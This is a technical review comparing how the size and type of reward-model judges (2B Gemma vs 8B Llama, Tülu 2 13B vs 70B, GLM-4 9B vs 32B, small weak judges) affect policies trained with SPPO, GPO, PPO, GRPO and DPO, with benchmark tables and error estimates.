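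This experiment keeps constant much of what made the published runs hard to compare. The starting policy is the same, the four judges learned from the same set of about 80,000 labelled pairs, and the same evaluators scored all the policies. The main exception is that the 2B judges are Gemma models from Google and the 8B judges are Llama models from Meta, so the two sizes also differ in family. The paper doesn't state how many prompts the policies trained on or how many answers they wrote to each.

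### How a GPM scores two answers

A GPM gives every answer a vector. In the simplest case the vector has two entries, v = (a, b), and the score for answer 1 against answer 2 is

s(1 beats 2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

The probability that answer 1 is better is σ(s), just as a Bradley-Terry judge applies σ to the difference between two rewards. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of s, so unlike in a pairwise preference model, the order of presentation cannot affect which answer is preferred. An answer compared with itself scores zero, so the probability is one half. If b equals 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a₁ − a₂, and the GPM becomes a Bradley-Terry judge.

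With both entries free to vary, the scores can form a circle. Take three invented answers:

| Answer | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.87 |

- A against B: 1.00 × 0.87 − 0.00 × (−0.50) = 0.87
- B against C: (−0.50) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.50) = 0.87
- C against A: (−0.50) × 0.00 − (−0.87) × 1.00 = 0.87

Since σ(0.87) is about 0.70, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of about 70%. The three vectors are 120° apart, and each answer beats any answer whose vector is less than 180° anticlockwise from its own.

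The GPMs in the experiments use vectors with two, four, six or eight entries. Each pair of entries gives a score of this kind, and the total is a weighted sum of these scores. The weights depend only on the prompt, so the model can in principle give more weight to one pair for a coding question and to another for a request for advice. Zhang and colleagues prove that eight entries are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among eight answers.

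They also tested this ability on circular preferences built from UltraFeedback, which rates each answer separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They made circles by switching the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on truthfulness. The GPM got 100% of the comparisons right and the Bradley-Terry judge between 50.0% and 62.9%. No fixed ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in such a circle right. But they measured accuracy on the training data, after 50 passes through a few hundred examples. The test confirms that a GPM can store circular preferences, but it does not measure how common they are among a chat model's answers. If they are rare, being able to represent them would help a GPM little.

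### How GPO differs from SPPO

SPPO's target for an answer depends on its average probability of winning. GPO replaces this with the average score, before σ turns the score into a probability:

L_GPO = ( log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − ŝ(y) / β )²

Here ŝ(y) is the average of s(y beats yₖ) over the K answers that the policy wrote to the prompt, and β scales the target. Zhang and colleagues set to zero the term that would make the probabilities add up to one, arguing that late in training the judge can hardly distinguish the new policy from the old one.

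The change matters most when the judge is confident. If an answer's chance of winning rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its distance from one half, which SPPO uses, grows from 0.40 to 0.49, while its score, which GPO uses, more than doubles from 2.2 to 4.6. With a Bradley-Terry judge, ŝ(y) is the answer's reward minus the average reward of all K answers, so an outlying reward has a direct and almost unlimited effect on the target.

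Two judges can rank every answer identically and still train the policy differently under GPO if one gives scores that are further apart. A larger judge may well be both more accurate and more confident, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Accuracy of the four judges

On RewardBench the 8B judges are clearly better.

| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
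|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B Bradley-Terry | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| 2B GPM | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| 8B Bradley-Terry | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| 8B GPM | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

Moving from 2B to 8B adds 15.7 points for the Bradley-Terry judge and 9.6 for the GPM. The judge's type matters much more at 2B, where the GPM leads by 7.4 points, than at 8B, where it leads by 1.3. The GPM scores are slightly inflated because each is the best result from four vector lengths on this same benchmark, but even the worst of the four beats the Bradley-Terry judge at both sizes.

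If static accuracy determined how good a policy becomes, the 8B judges should win easily.

### Win rates after three rounds

The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results after round three, with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator. The untrained model has a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 23.07% and a raw win rate of 23.34%.

| Loss and judge type | LC, 2B judge | LC, 8B judge | Change | Raw, 2B judge | Raw, 8B judge | Change |
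|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Bradley-Terry | 40.01 | 42.55 | +2.54 | 42.12 | 40.92 | −1.20 |
| SPPO, GPM | 36.06 | 39.45 | +3.39 | 45.61 | 41.64 | −3.97 |
| GPO, Bradley-Terry | 42.21 | 40.37 | −1.84 | 44.20 | 38.56 | −5.64 |
| GPO, GPM | 37.74 | 38.98 | +1.24 | 48.25 | 41.54 | −6.71 |

Compared with the 2B judge, the 8B judge raises the LC win rate in three of four settings and lowers the raw win rate in all four. Both effects are small next to the gain from training, which is between 13 and 19.5 points of LC win rate with any of the judges. The policy trained with the 2B Bradley-Terry judge finished within half a point of the best LC score in the table, even though that judge was by far the least accurate of the four.

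Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the same policies, and the picture is worse for the 8B judges.

| Loss and judge type | LC, 2B judge | LC, 8B judge | Change | Raw, 2B judge | Raw, 8B judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Bradley-Terry | 66.81 | 63.71 | −3.10 | 67.14 | 58.38 | −8.76 |
| SPPO, GPM | 60.77 | 61.64 | +0.87 | 70.91 | 63.42 | −7.49 |
| GPO, Bradley-Terry | 71.75 | 62.63 | −9.12 | 71.68 | 59.17 | −12.51 |
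| GPO, GPM | 64.52 | 62.51 | −2.01 | 74.78 | 67.48 | −7.30 |

The LC win rate now falls in three settings out of four. The disagreement is clearer across all three rounds, where the 8B judge's policy has the higher LC win rate in 11 of 12 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator, but the 2B judge's policy has it in 10 of 12 when GPT-4o-mini evaluates the same policies.

There is reason to give the LC figures from GPT-4o-mini less weight. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warned in the first version of their study, *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models*, released in October 2024, that the length correction relies on a regression fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and does not apply to other evaluators. The final version reports corrected figures for GPT-4o-mini anyway. It also gives the untrained model the same LC win rate, 23.07%, under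 both evaluators, although its raw win rate is 23.34% under one and 32.26% under the other, so the LC figure looks copied from one table to the other.

Raw win rates, which need no such regression, are still lower for the 8B judges under both evaluators. The average gap is 9.0 points with GPT-4o-mini and 4.4 with the other evaluator.

### Shorter answers, with one exception

Answer length is part of the explanation. The table below gives the average answer length after round three and the MT-Bench scores. The untrained model averages 1,959 and scores 8.03.

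| Loss and judge type | Length, 2B judge | Length, 8B judge | MT-Bench, 2B judge | MT-Bench, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Bradley-Terry | 2,136 | 1,948 | 8.05 | 8.17 |
| SPPO, GPM | 2,498 | 2,385 | 8.12 | 8.12 |
| GPO, Bradley-Terry | 2,151 | 1,969 | 8.25 | 8.26 |
| GPO, GPM | 2,582 | 3,249 | 8.12 | 7.54 |

The paper's caption gives these lengths in tokens, but they are almost certainly in characters, the usual unit for AlpacaEval. If the untrained model's answers averaged 1,959 tokens, they would be about 1,500 words long, which is far too long for this model and these prompts. An average of 1,959 characters is about 300 words, a more ordinary length.

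Policies trained with an 8B judge write shorter answers than those trained with a 2B judge in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the three rounds. An evaluator that favours long answers will therefore score them lower, and a length correction will reverse some of that loss. This fits the SPPO results under GPT-4 Turbo, where the raw win rate is lower with the 8B judge but the length-controlled (LC) win rate is higher.

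Length doesn't explain every result. With GPO and a Bradley-Terry judge, the two policies' answers differ in length by only 9%, yet GPT-4o-mini's ratings put the 2B judge's policy 12.5 points ahead before the length correction and 9.1 points ahead after it. GPT-4 Turbo also rates the 2B judge's policy higher on both measures. Something other than length separates these two policies, and nothing in the paper indicates what it is.

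The exception is GPO with the 8B GPM, where the average length jumped from 2,115 in round two to 3,249 in round three. The length correction lowers this policy's win rate under GPT-4 Turbo by only 2.6 points, compared with 10.5 points for the 2B GPM's policy, whose answers are shorter. So the extra text did little to raise the win rate. A minority of very long answers may have pulled up the average without adding much to the correction, which grows little once length differences are very large, but the average alone can't confirm this.

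Judge size has almost no effect on MT-Bench scores in the other three settings. In this one, the policy trained with the 8B judge scores 0.58 lower than the one trained with the 2B judge and about half a point lower than the untrained model.

### The third round with an 8B judge

Zhang and colleagues write that SPPO and GPO both improve with successive rounds and that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO. Under GPT-4 Turbo, the first claim holds for six of the eight runs. The exceptions are the two GPO runs with an 8B judge, which got worse in the last round.

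| | Bradley-Terry, round 2 | Bradley-Terry, round 3 | GPM, round 2 | GPM, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate, GPT-4 Turbo | 41.79 | 40.37 | 40.81 | 38.98 |
| Raw win rate, GPT-4 Turbo | 40.11 | 38.56 | 42.80 | 41.54 |
| LC win rate, GPT-4o-mini | 60.75 | 62.63 | 59.86 | 62.51 |
| Raw win rate, GPT-4o-mini | 56.30 | 59.17 | 60.37 | 67.48 |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.26 | 8.13 | 7.54 |
| Average length | 1,933 | 1,969 | 2,115 | 3,249 |

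GPT-4o-mini scores both runs higher in round three, by either measure. In the GPM column, answers grew by more than half, and the raw win rate rose by 7 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge but fell by 1 with GPT-4 Turbo. The MT-Bench score dropped by 0.59. A reader who saw only the GPT-4o-mini figures would conclude that the third round had succeeded.

The claim that GPO beats SPPO also fails in round three with the 8B judges. There, SPPO finishes ahead as scored by GPT-4 Turbo, by 2.2 points of LC win rate with the Bradley-Terry judge and 0.5 with the GPM. The claim holds in every setting in rounds one and two, and with the 2B judges in round three.

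These falls also affect the comparison between judge sizes. After round two, the policy trained with the 8B judge had the higher LC win rate under GPT-4 Turbo in all four settings, by 2.9 to 4.0 points. A third round reversed the order in one setting and cut the lead to 1.2 points in another. The apparent benefit of a larger judge for GPO therefore depends here on whether training stops after two rounds or three.

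The decline could be over-optimisation. Checking this would require the scores that each judge gave its own policy in each round, which the paper doesn't report.

### How much of this could be chance

The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars, so the likely error has to come from a rough calculation. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts were a plain win or loss, a policy with a true win rate of 42% would have a standard error of

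√( 0.42 × 0.58 / 805 ) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

The evaluator's verdicts are probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses, so the real standard error is probably a little lower. Lanchantin and colleagues reported standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points for LC win rates on the same benchmark. For the difference between two independent policies, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large, or 2 to 2.5 points. Both policies answer the same prompts, which cancels some of the noise, but the paper doesn't include the prompt-by-prompt results needed to calculate how much. As a rule of thumb, a single difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

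By that standard, none of the four LC changes under GPT-4 Turbo is distinguishable from zero, and neither is any single fall in the third round. The changes in raw win rate are distinguishable from zero for the two GPO settings under GPT-4 Turbo and for all four settings under GPT-4o-mini. The 9-point fall in LC win rate for GPO with a Bradley-Terry judge is also distinguishable from zero.

Under GPT-4 Turbo, 11 of the 12 comparisons favour the 8B judges, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the comparisons are not independent. Each round continues from the last, every comparison uses the same 805 prompts, and only four judges are involved. If the 2B Bradley-Terry judge were unusually good or bad by chance after its own training, that would affect six of the twelve comparisons.

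Sampling error on the benchmark also doesn't include variation between training runs. Two runs with the same judge but different seeds would produce different policies, and the final paper doesn't show how much they might differ.

### The first version as a partial repeat

The 2024 version helps with this because it contains the same eight runs with different results. For the final version, the group made two changes. It used a decontaminated copy of the judges' training data, without examples that overlap with the test set, and lowered the 2B judges' learning rate to match that of the 8B judges. The final runs are therefore not an exact repeat, but those with 8B judges are fairly close because only the judges' training data changed.

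The table shows the change in win rate after round three, in points, from using an 8B judge instead of a 2B judge. GPT-4 Turbo was the evaluator.

| Loss and judge type | LC, 2024 version | LC, final version | Raw, 2024 version | Raw, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Bradley-Terry | +1.69 | +2.54 | −5.89 | −1.20 |
| SPPO, GPM | +4.42 | +3.39 | −6.06 | −3.97 |
| GPO, Bradley-Terry | +3.37 | −1.84 | +0.53 | −5.64 |
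| GPO, GPM | +2.68 | +1.24 | −4.92 | −6.71 |

Across both versions, the larger judge still raises the LC win rate and lowers the raw win rate, each in seven of eight cases. The 2024 version also used a third evaluator, the open model DeepSeek-V2, which gave policies trained with the 8B judges lower raw win rates in all four settings.

The details differ between the 2024 and final versions of the paper. For GPO with a Bradley-Terry judge, the effect of moving from a 2B to an 8B judge changes sign on both measures. In the 2024 version, neither 8B GPO run loses LC win rate in the third round. That version also reports a sharp increase in answer length for GPO with the 8B Bradley-Terry judge, whose policy reached an average of 3,445 characters, compared with 2,157 for the policy trained with the GPM judge. In the final version, the sharp increase occurs with the GPM judge instead. Because the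 type of judge differs between the two cases, GPO itself is the likelier cause. It seems prone to runaway answer length in the third round when an 8B judge supplies the scores.

The win rates of the policies trained with 8B judges changed by up to 2.2 points (LC) and 4.8 points (raw) between the versions, although the judges themselves had changed little. These differences are about as large as most of the effects of judge size.

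The new settings changed the 2B judges much more, raising the Bradley-Terry judge's RewardBench average from 68.9 to 74.85 and the GPM's from 74.5 to 82.29. One of the four policies trained with these judges gained 3.4 points of LC win rate, and the other three moved by about a point or less. With judge size and family unchanged, six to eight points of extra static accuracy had only a small effect on the policies.

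### Tests with right answers

The 2024 version, unlike the final one, also has results on six tests that don't need a model as evaluator. The group ran them with the settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The table gives the scores after round three on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, along with the average over all six tests.

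| | TruthfulQA, 2B judge | TruthfulQA, 8B judge | GSM8K, 2B judge | GSM8K, 8B judge | Average, 2B judge | Average, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Bradley-Terry | 52.21 | 55.80 | 75.82 | 77.26 | 68.47 | 69.93 |
| SPPO, GPM | 52.95 | 55.66 | 75.36 | 77.41 | 68.52 | 69.63 |
| GPO, Bradley-Terry | 53.16 | 56.44 | 75.59 | 77.33 | 68.44 | 69.04 |
| GPO, GPM | 53.54 | 55.87 | 76.12 | 76.35 | 68.34 | 68.94 |
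| Untrained model | 51.66 | 51.66 | 76.04 | 76.04 | 68.30 | 68.30 |

The 8B judges win every comparison here. Their margins on GSM8K are small enough that they could be due to chance, but their lead of 2.3 to 3.6 points on TruthfulQA is consistent across both losses and both types of judge. The group also ran the six tests under a second set of default settings, and the 8B judges again had the higher average in all four cases.

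These results are the best evidence in either version that the larger judges helped, and they come from the tests that depend least on an evaluator's taste. The benefit is modest, though, with the six-test average rising 0.6 to 1.6 points over the untrained model with an 8B judge and barely changing with a 2B judge. In both GPO runs with an 8B judge, the average was highest after the first round and fell in each later one, even while AlpacaEval win rates were still rising.

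### Bradley-Terry or GPM

The judge's type has a more consistent effect than its size. The table shows how the policy trained with the GPM judge differs from the one trained with the Bradley-Terry judge after round three in the final version, with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator.

| Judge size and loss | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | −3.95 | +3.49 | +362 |
| 2B, GPO | −4.47 | +4.05 | +431 |
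| 8B, SPPO | −3.10 | +0.72 | +437 |
| 8B, GPO | −1.39 | +2.98 | +1,280 |

Across the three rounds, the GPM's policy has the higher raw win rate and writes longer answers in all 12 comparisons, but it has the higher LC win rate in only two, both in round one. With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the GPM's policy after round three is ahead on raw win rate and behind on LC win rate in every setting. The same is true in the 2024 version, with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator.

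The paper's main results table bolds the GPM's raw win rates, which are higher than the Bradley-Terry judge's in every comparison, and the paper bases its conclusion on them. The length-controlled (LC) win rates, which are designed to correct for this difference in response length, support the opposite conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues discuss this in an appendix, where they suggest that a vector can represent several merits at once, such as helpfulness, detail and style, so a GPM may give more credit to an answer that covers several aspects of a question. The policy then learns to write such answers, which the length correction penalises. This is possible, but they don't test it. A GPM with a plain bias towards long answers would produce the same table. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require human readers or a set of long answers that are no better than the short ones.

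The paper tries to remedy this with a version of GPO that divides each answer's log ratio by its length. After one round with 2B judges and GPT-4o-mini as evaluator, this version gave LC win rates of 45.55% with the GPM and 45.51% with the Bradley-Terry judge. These are about 10 and 8 points lower than the 55.66% and 53.15% that ordinary GPO gave under the same conditions. The answers were no shorter either, at 2,112 characters for the GPM's policy with length normalisation and 2,102 without it. The paper still takes the win rates as a sign that length normalisation can help.

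The claimed size of the GPM's advantage has also changed between versions. Zhang and colleagues claimed margins of up to 5.6% on RewardBench and 9.3% on downstream benchmarks in the abstract of the 2024 version, then gave 9.1% and 8.3% for a 2025 workshop. They mention improvements in the abstract of the final version but give no figures.

### Gemma judges and Llama judges

Even if every difference between the 2B and 8B columns were real, size might not be the cause. Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from different companies, which trained them on different data. The gap of 10 to 16 points on RewardBench therefore combines the effects of having more parameters and starting from a different model.

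The model family could matter in another way, because the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is itself a Llama model of the same size as the 8B judges. If judges favour their own style, as the evaluators do, an 8B Llama judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble what the policy already writes, while a Gemma judge moves the policy towards a different style. That might be why the 8B judges' policies stayed closer to the untrained model's answer length in the first two rounds of SPPO with a GPM, and why they did better on TruthfulQA. This is a guess, and the obvious way to check it would be to use a smaller Llama judge.

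A larger Gemma judge would also have helped. The final paper lists Gemma-2-9B-it in its training settings, with the same learning rate as the other two models, but reports no RewardBench scores for a judge based on it and no policies trained with one.

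## Other experiments that change only the judge

Zhang and colleagues' 2B and 8B judges came from different model families. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, avoided that problem by building 13B and 70B judges from one family, Tülu 2, a set of chat models fine-tuned from Llama 2. They used each judge to train the 13B Tülu 2 model. On average over 11 benchmarks, the model trained with the 70B judge scored 0.6 points higher than the one trained with the 13B judge, and most of that small difference came from one mathematics test.

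### How PPO uses a judge

Ivison and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. DPO only needs to know which of two answers the judge preferred, whereas PPO trains on the judge's score itself. It looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting model.

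At each step, the policy writes one answer to each of 64 prompts, and the judge scores the finished answers. Another network, the value model, predicts each answer's score from the unfinished text. When an answer scores higher than predicted, training makes the words that led to that score more likely. Training is fully online, with no separate rounds, and one pass over 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts takes about 950 steps.

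Under PPO, as under GPO, the KL penalty restrains the policy less when the judge's scores are further apart. Ivison and colleagues don't rescale the scores, but they report that their runs were quite robust to differences in range.

### A 13B policy with 13B and 70B judges

Ivison and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry judges at each of two sizes, 13B and 70B. One was trained on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 labelled pairs. They also used two sets of prompts for the policy, UltraFeedback and a version with extra mathematics and coding, which gives four comparisons between the sizes. The untrained policy scores 46.0 on GSM8K and 56.8 on average.

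| Judge's training data | Policy's prompts | GSM8K, 13B judge | GSM8K, 70B judge | Average, 13B judge | Average, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback | with extra maths and code | 54.5 | 56.5 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Six datasets | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 51.5 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Six datasets | with extra maths and code | 50.5 | 52.0 | 60.9 | 61.1 |

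The larger judge gives better results in every comparison, but usually by a small margin. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of a difference between two policies is about 1.9 points. Only the 5-point gain in the first row clearly exceeds this, and it is the one the paper's abstract mentions.

The other benchmarks in that first row changed little. The policy trained with the 70B judge scored 1.4 points higher on instruction following and 0.8 higher on truthfulness, about the same on safety, and slightly lower on coding and factual knowledge. Its reasoning score, which averages GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), was 1.9 points higher. Its GSM8K score was 5 points higher, so its Big-Bench Hard score must have been about a point lower.

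The 70B judge could recognise good answers to Big-Bench Hard questions. When it picked the best of 16 answers from the untrained policy, the score rose from 49.5% to 59.9%, while the 13B judge's picks scored 50.0%. PPO with the 70B judge still didn't improve the policy on these questions, perhaps because the UltraFeedback prompts contain few tasks of this kind. On GSM8K, where training did help, the 70B judge's picks scored 67.0%, nine points above the policy trained with it.

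The larger judges helped more when the policy was trained on prompts that matched the test. With questions from GSM8K's own training set, both 70B judges produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62%, 16 points above its starting score. The 13B judge trained on UltraFeedback produced a worse policy with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this judge generalised poorly to prompts unlike its training data. Using a larger judge didn't remove the problem, since even the 70B UltraFeedback judge had trouble with mathematics questions collected from real users.

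On AlpacaEval 2.0, the effect of judge size depended on the judge's training data. The LC win rate rose from 26.1% to 26.7% with UltraFeedback judges, and from 25.7% to 31.6% with the judges trained on six datasets. The second gain is too large to be sampling noise on the benchmark, but it may not be due to the judge alone.

### What else changed with the 70B judge

Ivison and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.05 for the 13B judges and 0.0325 for the 70B judges. If an answer has become e^20 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the penalty is 1 point of reward at the first setting and 0.65 at the second. The policy with the 70B judge can therefore move about 50% further from the starting model for the same penalty.

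Using a different β for each judge was reasonable, because lowering it badly hurt the policy trained with the 13B judge, while the 70B judge's policy did better at a lower value. Separate settings show each judge near its best, and a judge that works with a weaker penalty has the advantage of being easier to tune. But AlpacaEval win rates tended to rise as β fell, so the lower setting may account for part of the 5.9-point gain.

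The value model probably changed too. Ivison and colleagues start it as a copy of the judge, so the run with a 70B judge presumably also used a 70B value model. A better value model predicts an unfinished answer's final score more accurately, which could improve training even if the judge's scores were no better.

When training stops also affects which benchmark scores seem to improve. Ivison and colleagues continued one run with the 70B judge for three passes over the prompts. The AlpacaEval win rate kept rising, but the GSM8K score peaked after the first pass, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a minimum length, peaked after half a pass.

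Even with these advantages, the 70B judge made less difference than the choice of training data for a 13B judge. In a separate set of PPO runs, the policy's average score was 55.9 with a judge trained on Chatbot Arena votes, 57.3 with Stack Exchange, 57.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 58.7 with Nectar and 62.2 with UltraFeedback. The policy's prompts came from the same dataset as the judge's labels, so they account for some of this 6.3-point range, but the range is about ten times the 0.6 points from the larger judge. Ivison and colleagues recommend a large judge for the best results, but add that a 13B judge does almost as well when computing power is limited.

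### A 9B policy with 9B and 32B judges

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the Chinese chat model GLM-4 with judges of 9 and about 32 billion parameters. Both judges learned from the same data, with minimal changes to their training settings. Reasoning tasks benefited more consistently from the larger judge.

Like ordinary Bradley-Terry judges, these judges learned from preference pairs for chat. For mathematics and code, which made up about 60% of the data, they instead learned to predict whether an answer was correct.

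Hou and colleagues used two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO has no value model and compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt. With both methods, they subtracted the average score for the prompt from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 would give the same result. A larger judge therefore can't have more influence just because its scores are more widely spread, which removes one of the doubts about the runs with Tülu 2.

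The table shows how many points the policy gained from using the 32B judge instead of the 9B judge. The benchmarks test competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench) and academic subjects through multiple-choice questions (MMLU).

| Method and answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 answers | +2.1 | +2.5 | +0.3 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
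| GRPO, 4 answers | +1.3 | +1.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| PPO, 16 answers | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +1.7 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | +0.1 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The 32B judge is ahead in all 16 comparisons on mathematics, science and code. Most of the differences, including all four on GSM8K, are small enough individually to be due to chance. The consistent lead across all 16 is less likely to be due to chance, but every comparison involves the same two judges, so an unlucky training run for the 9B judge would affect them all.

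Averaged over the four settings, training raised the five-test average by 1.9 points with the 9B judge and by almost 3 points with the 32B judge. Hou and colleagues call the gains from the larger judge modest. They are small in absolute terms, but they increased the benefit of training by about half.

In the GRPO rows, the larger judge can only have helped through its scores, because GRPO has no value model. The gains there are at least as large as with PPO, so a better value model can't be the whole explanation in this experiment.

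A larger judge was also a better use of computation than more answers. With the 9B judge, going from 4 to 16 answers per prompt raised the average by 0.7 points under PPO and 1.1 under GRPO. Keeping 4 answers and switching to the 32B judge raised it by 1.2 and 1.6. Quadrupling the number of answers quadruples the writing, scoring and training, whereas a larger judge only adds computation to the scoring. Ivison and colleagues found that writing the answers took more than 95% of their training time.

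On chat, the policy trained with the 9B judge clearly outperformed the one trained with the larger judge. Hou and colleagues measured this on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general helpfulness, after removing its reasoning questions. They suggest that the larger judge fitted the noise in the preference labels. They don't test this, but it is plausible, because labels for chat answers depend partly on the labeller's taste, whereas an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong regardless of who labels it. Extra parameters can help a judge check mathematical reasoning, but on chat they may only help it memorise inconsistent labels.

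Larger judges helped on fairly similar tests across these experiments. Ivison and colleagues found improvement on GSM8K, and Hou and colleagues found it on all four tests of mathematics, science and code. In the first version of the 2B and 8B comparison, the larger judges also helped more on tests with right answers than on raw win rates. Some of this is probably due to the judges' training data, since a mix that is 60% mathematics and code is likely to affect where a judge's extra capacity is useful.

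Hou and colleagues also varied the size of the policy. With the 32B judge, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B policy. The gain also shrank with policy size when the judge had 200 billion parameters, which suggests that the drop was not simply due to the 32B judge being too weak to improve a 200B policy. Larger policies start from higher scores and have less room to improve, which may explain both results.

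### Changing the labels in DPO training

Labels from a single source can produce different policies, even though DPO ignores the size of the judge's scores. In UltraFeedback, each answer has an overall grade from GPT-4 and separate grades for qualities such as honesty. Ivison and colleagues trained the 13B Tülu 2 policy with DPO on pairs chosen by the overall grade, then repeated the run with pairs chosen by the average of the separate grades. The benchmark average rose from 60.3 to 61.0, about the same gain as from replacing a 13B judge with a 70B judge in PPO.

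A small judge's labels may be good enough for DPO if the training makes good use of them. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) argue that a model as small as 125 million parameters can label training data about as well as people can. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) build on this in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* by giving more weight to the labels the small judge is confident about.

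The procedure has a single round. It starts with a public dataset of answer pairs labelled by people, such as HH-RLHF. A small judge is trained on 30% of the pairs and their human labels. It then labels the other 70% without access to their human labels, and a larger policy trains on the judge's labels. The policy never generates the answers it trains on, so the judge only has to label text much like its training data.

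Afzali and colleagues measured how often judges from the Qwen2.5 family agreed with the human labels (in per cent).

| Dataset | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 63.5 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 63.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | 60.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

A judge with 14 times as many parameters was only 3.2 points more accurate. Afzali and colleagues conclude that small judges can save computation without losing much label quality. But human labels for such data are inconsistent, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. Two judges could differ considerably in accuracy on the cases where people agree and still score only a few points apart overall. The main experiments train policies only with the smallest judges, so they don't show how much a slightly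 more accurate judge would improve a policy.

### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali and colleagues use Bradley-Terry judges, and the weight of a training pair depends on the gap between the two scores:

weight = 2 · ( σ( score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer ) − ½ )

If the judge gives the preferred answer a 55% chance of being better, the pair gets a weight of 0.1. At 95% the weight is 0.9. The DPO loss for each pair is multiplied by its weight, so close calls hardly affect the policy. A small judge probably makes most of its mistakes on close calls, so the weighting makes those mistakes less harmful.

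Afzali and colleagues report win rates, measured as how often a separate reward model scores the finished policy's answer above that of a model with only supervised training. Averaged over three datasets, a 13B OPT policy had a win rate of 58.4% with DPO on human labels, 57.9% with the method of Tao and Li, and 60.3% with confidence weighting. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-14B were 73.7%, 74.8% and 75.6%. The judges had 125 million parameters for the OPT policy and 0.5 billion for the Qwen policy.

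In a further test, they swapped the two judges between the model families. Together with the original results, this gives a small comparison in which the policy and data stay the same and the judge becomes four times as large. The figures are win rates on HH-RLHF.

| Policy | Method | OPT judge, 125M | Qwen judge, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | Tao and Li | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| OPT-13B | Confidence-weighted | 61.3 | 62.5 |
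| Qwen2.5-14B | Tao and Li | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Confidence-weighted | 79.7 | 80.6 |

The larger judge is ahead in every row, by 3.7 points in one and by about 1 point or less in the others, but the scores for these policies varied by roughly 2 to 4 points between three parts of the test set. The judges also come from different families. In its Bradley-Terry form, the 0.5B Qwen judge agreed with 63.2% of the human labels on HH-RLHF, slightly less than the 63.8% for the 125M OPT judge.

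### Why the weak-judge results need caution

The type of judge affected accuracy more than its size did. Tao and Li train the small model with DPO, as if it were a policy, and use the resulting change in an answer's probability as an implicit reward, preferring the answer whose probability rose more. Afzali and colleagues used the same small models and labels to compare these implicit judges with Bradley-Terry judges, which are trained to output a score. The implicit judges averaged 54.9% accuracy and the Bradley-Terry judges 64.8%. That gap of about 10 points is three times the gain from increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 7B.

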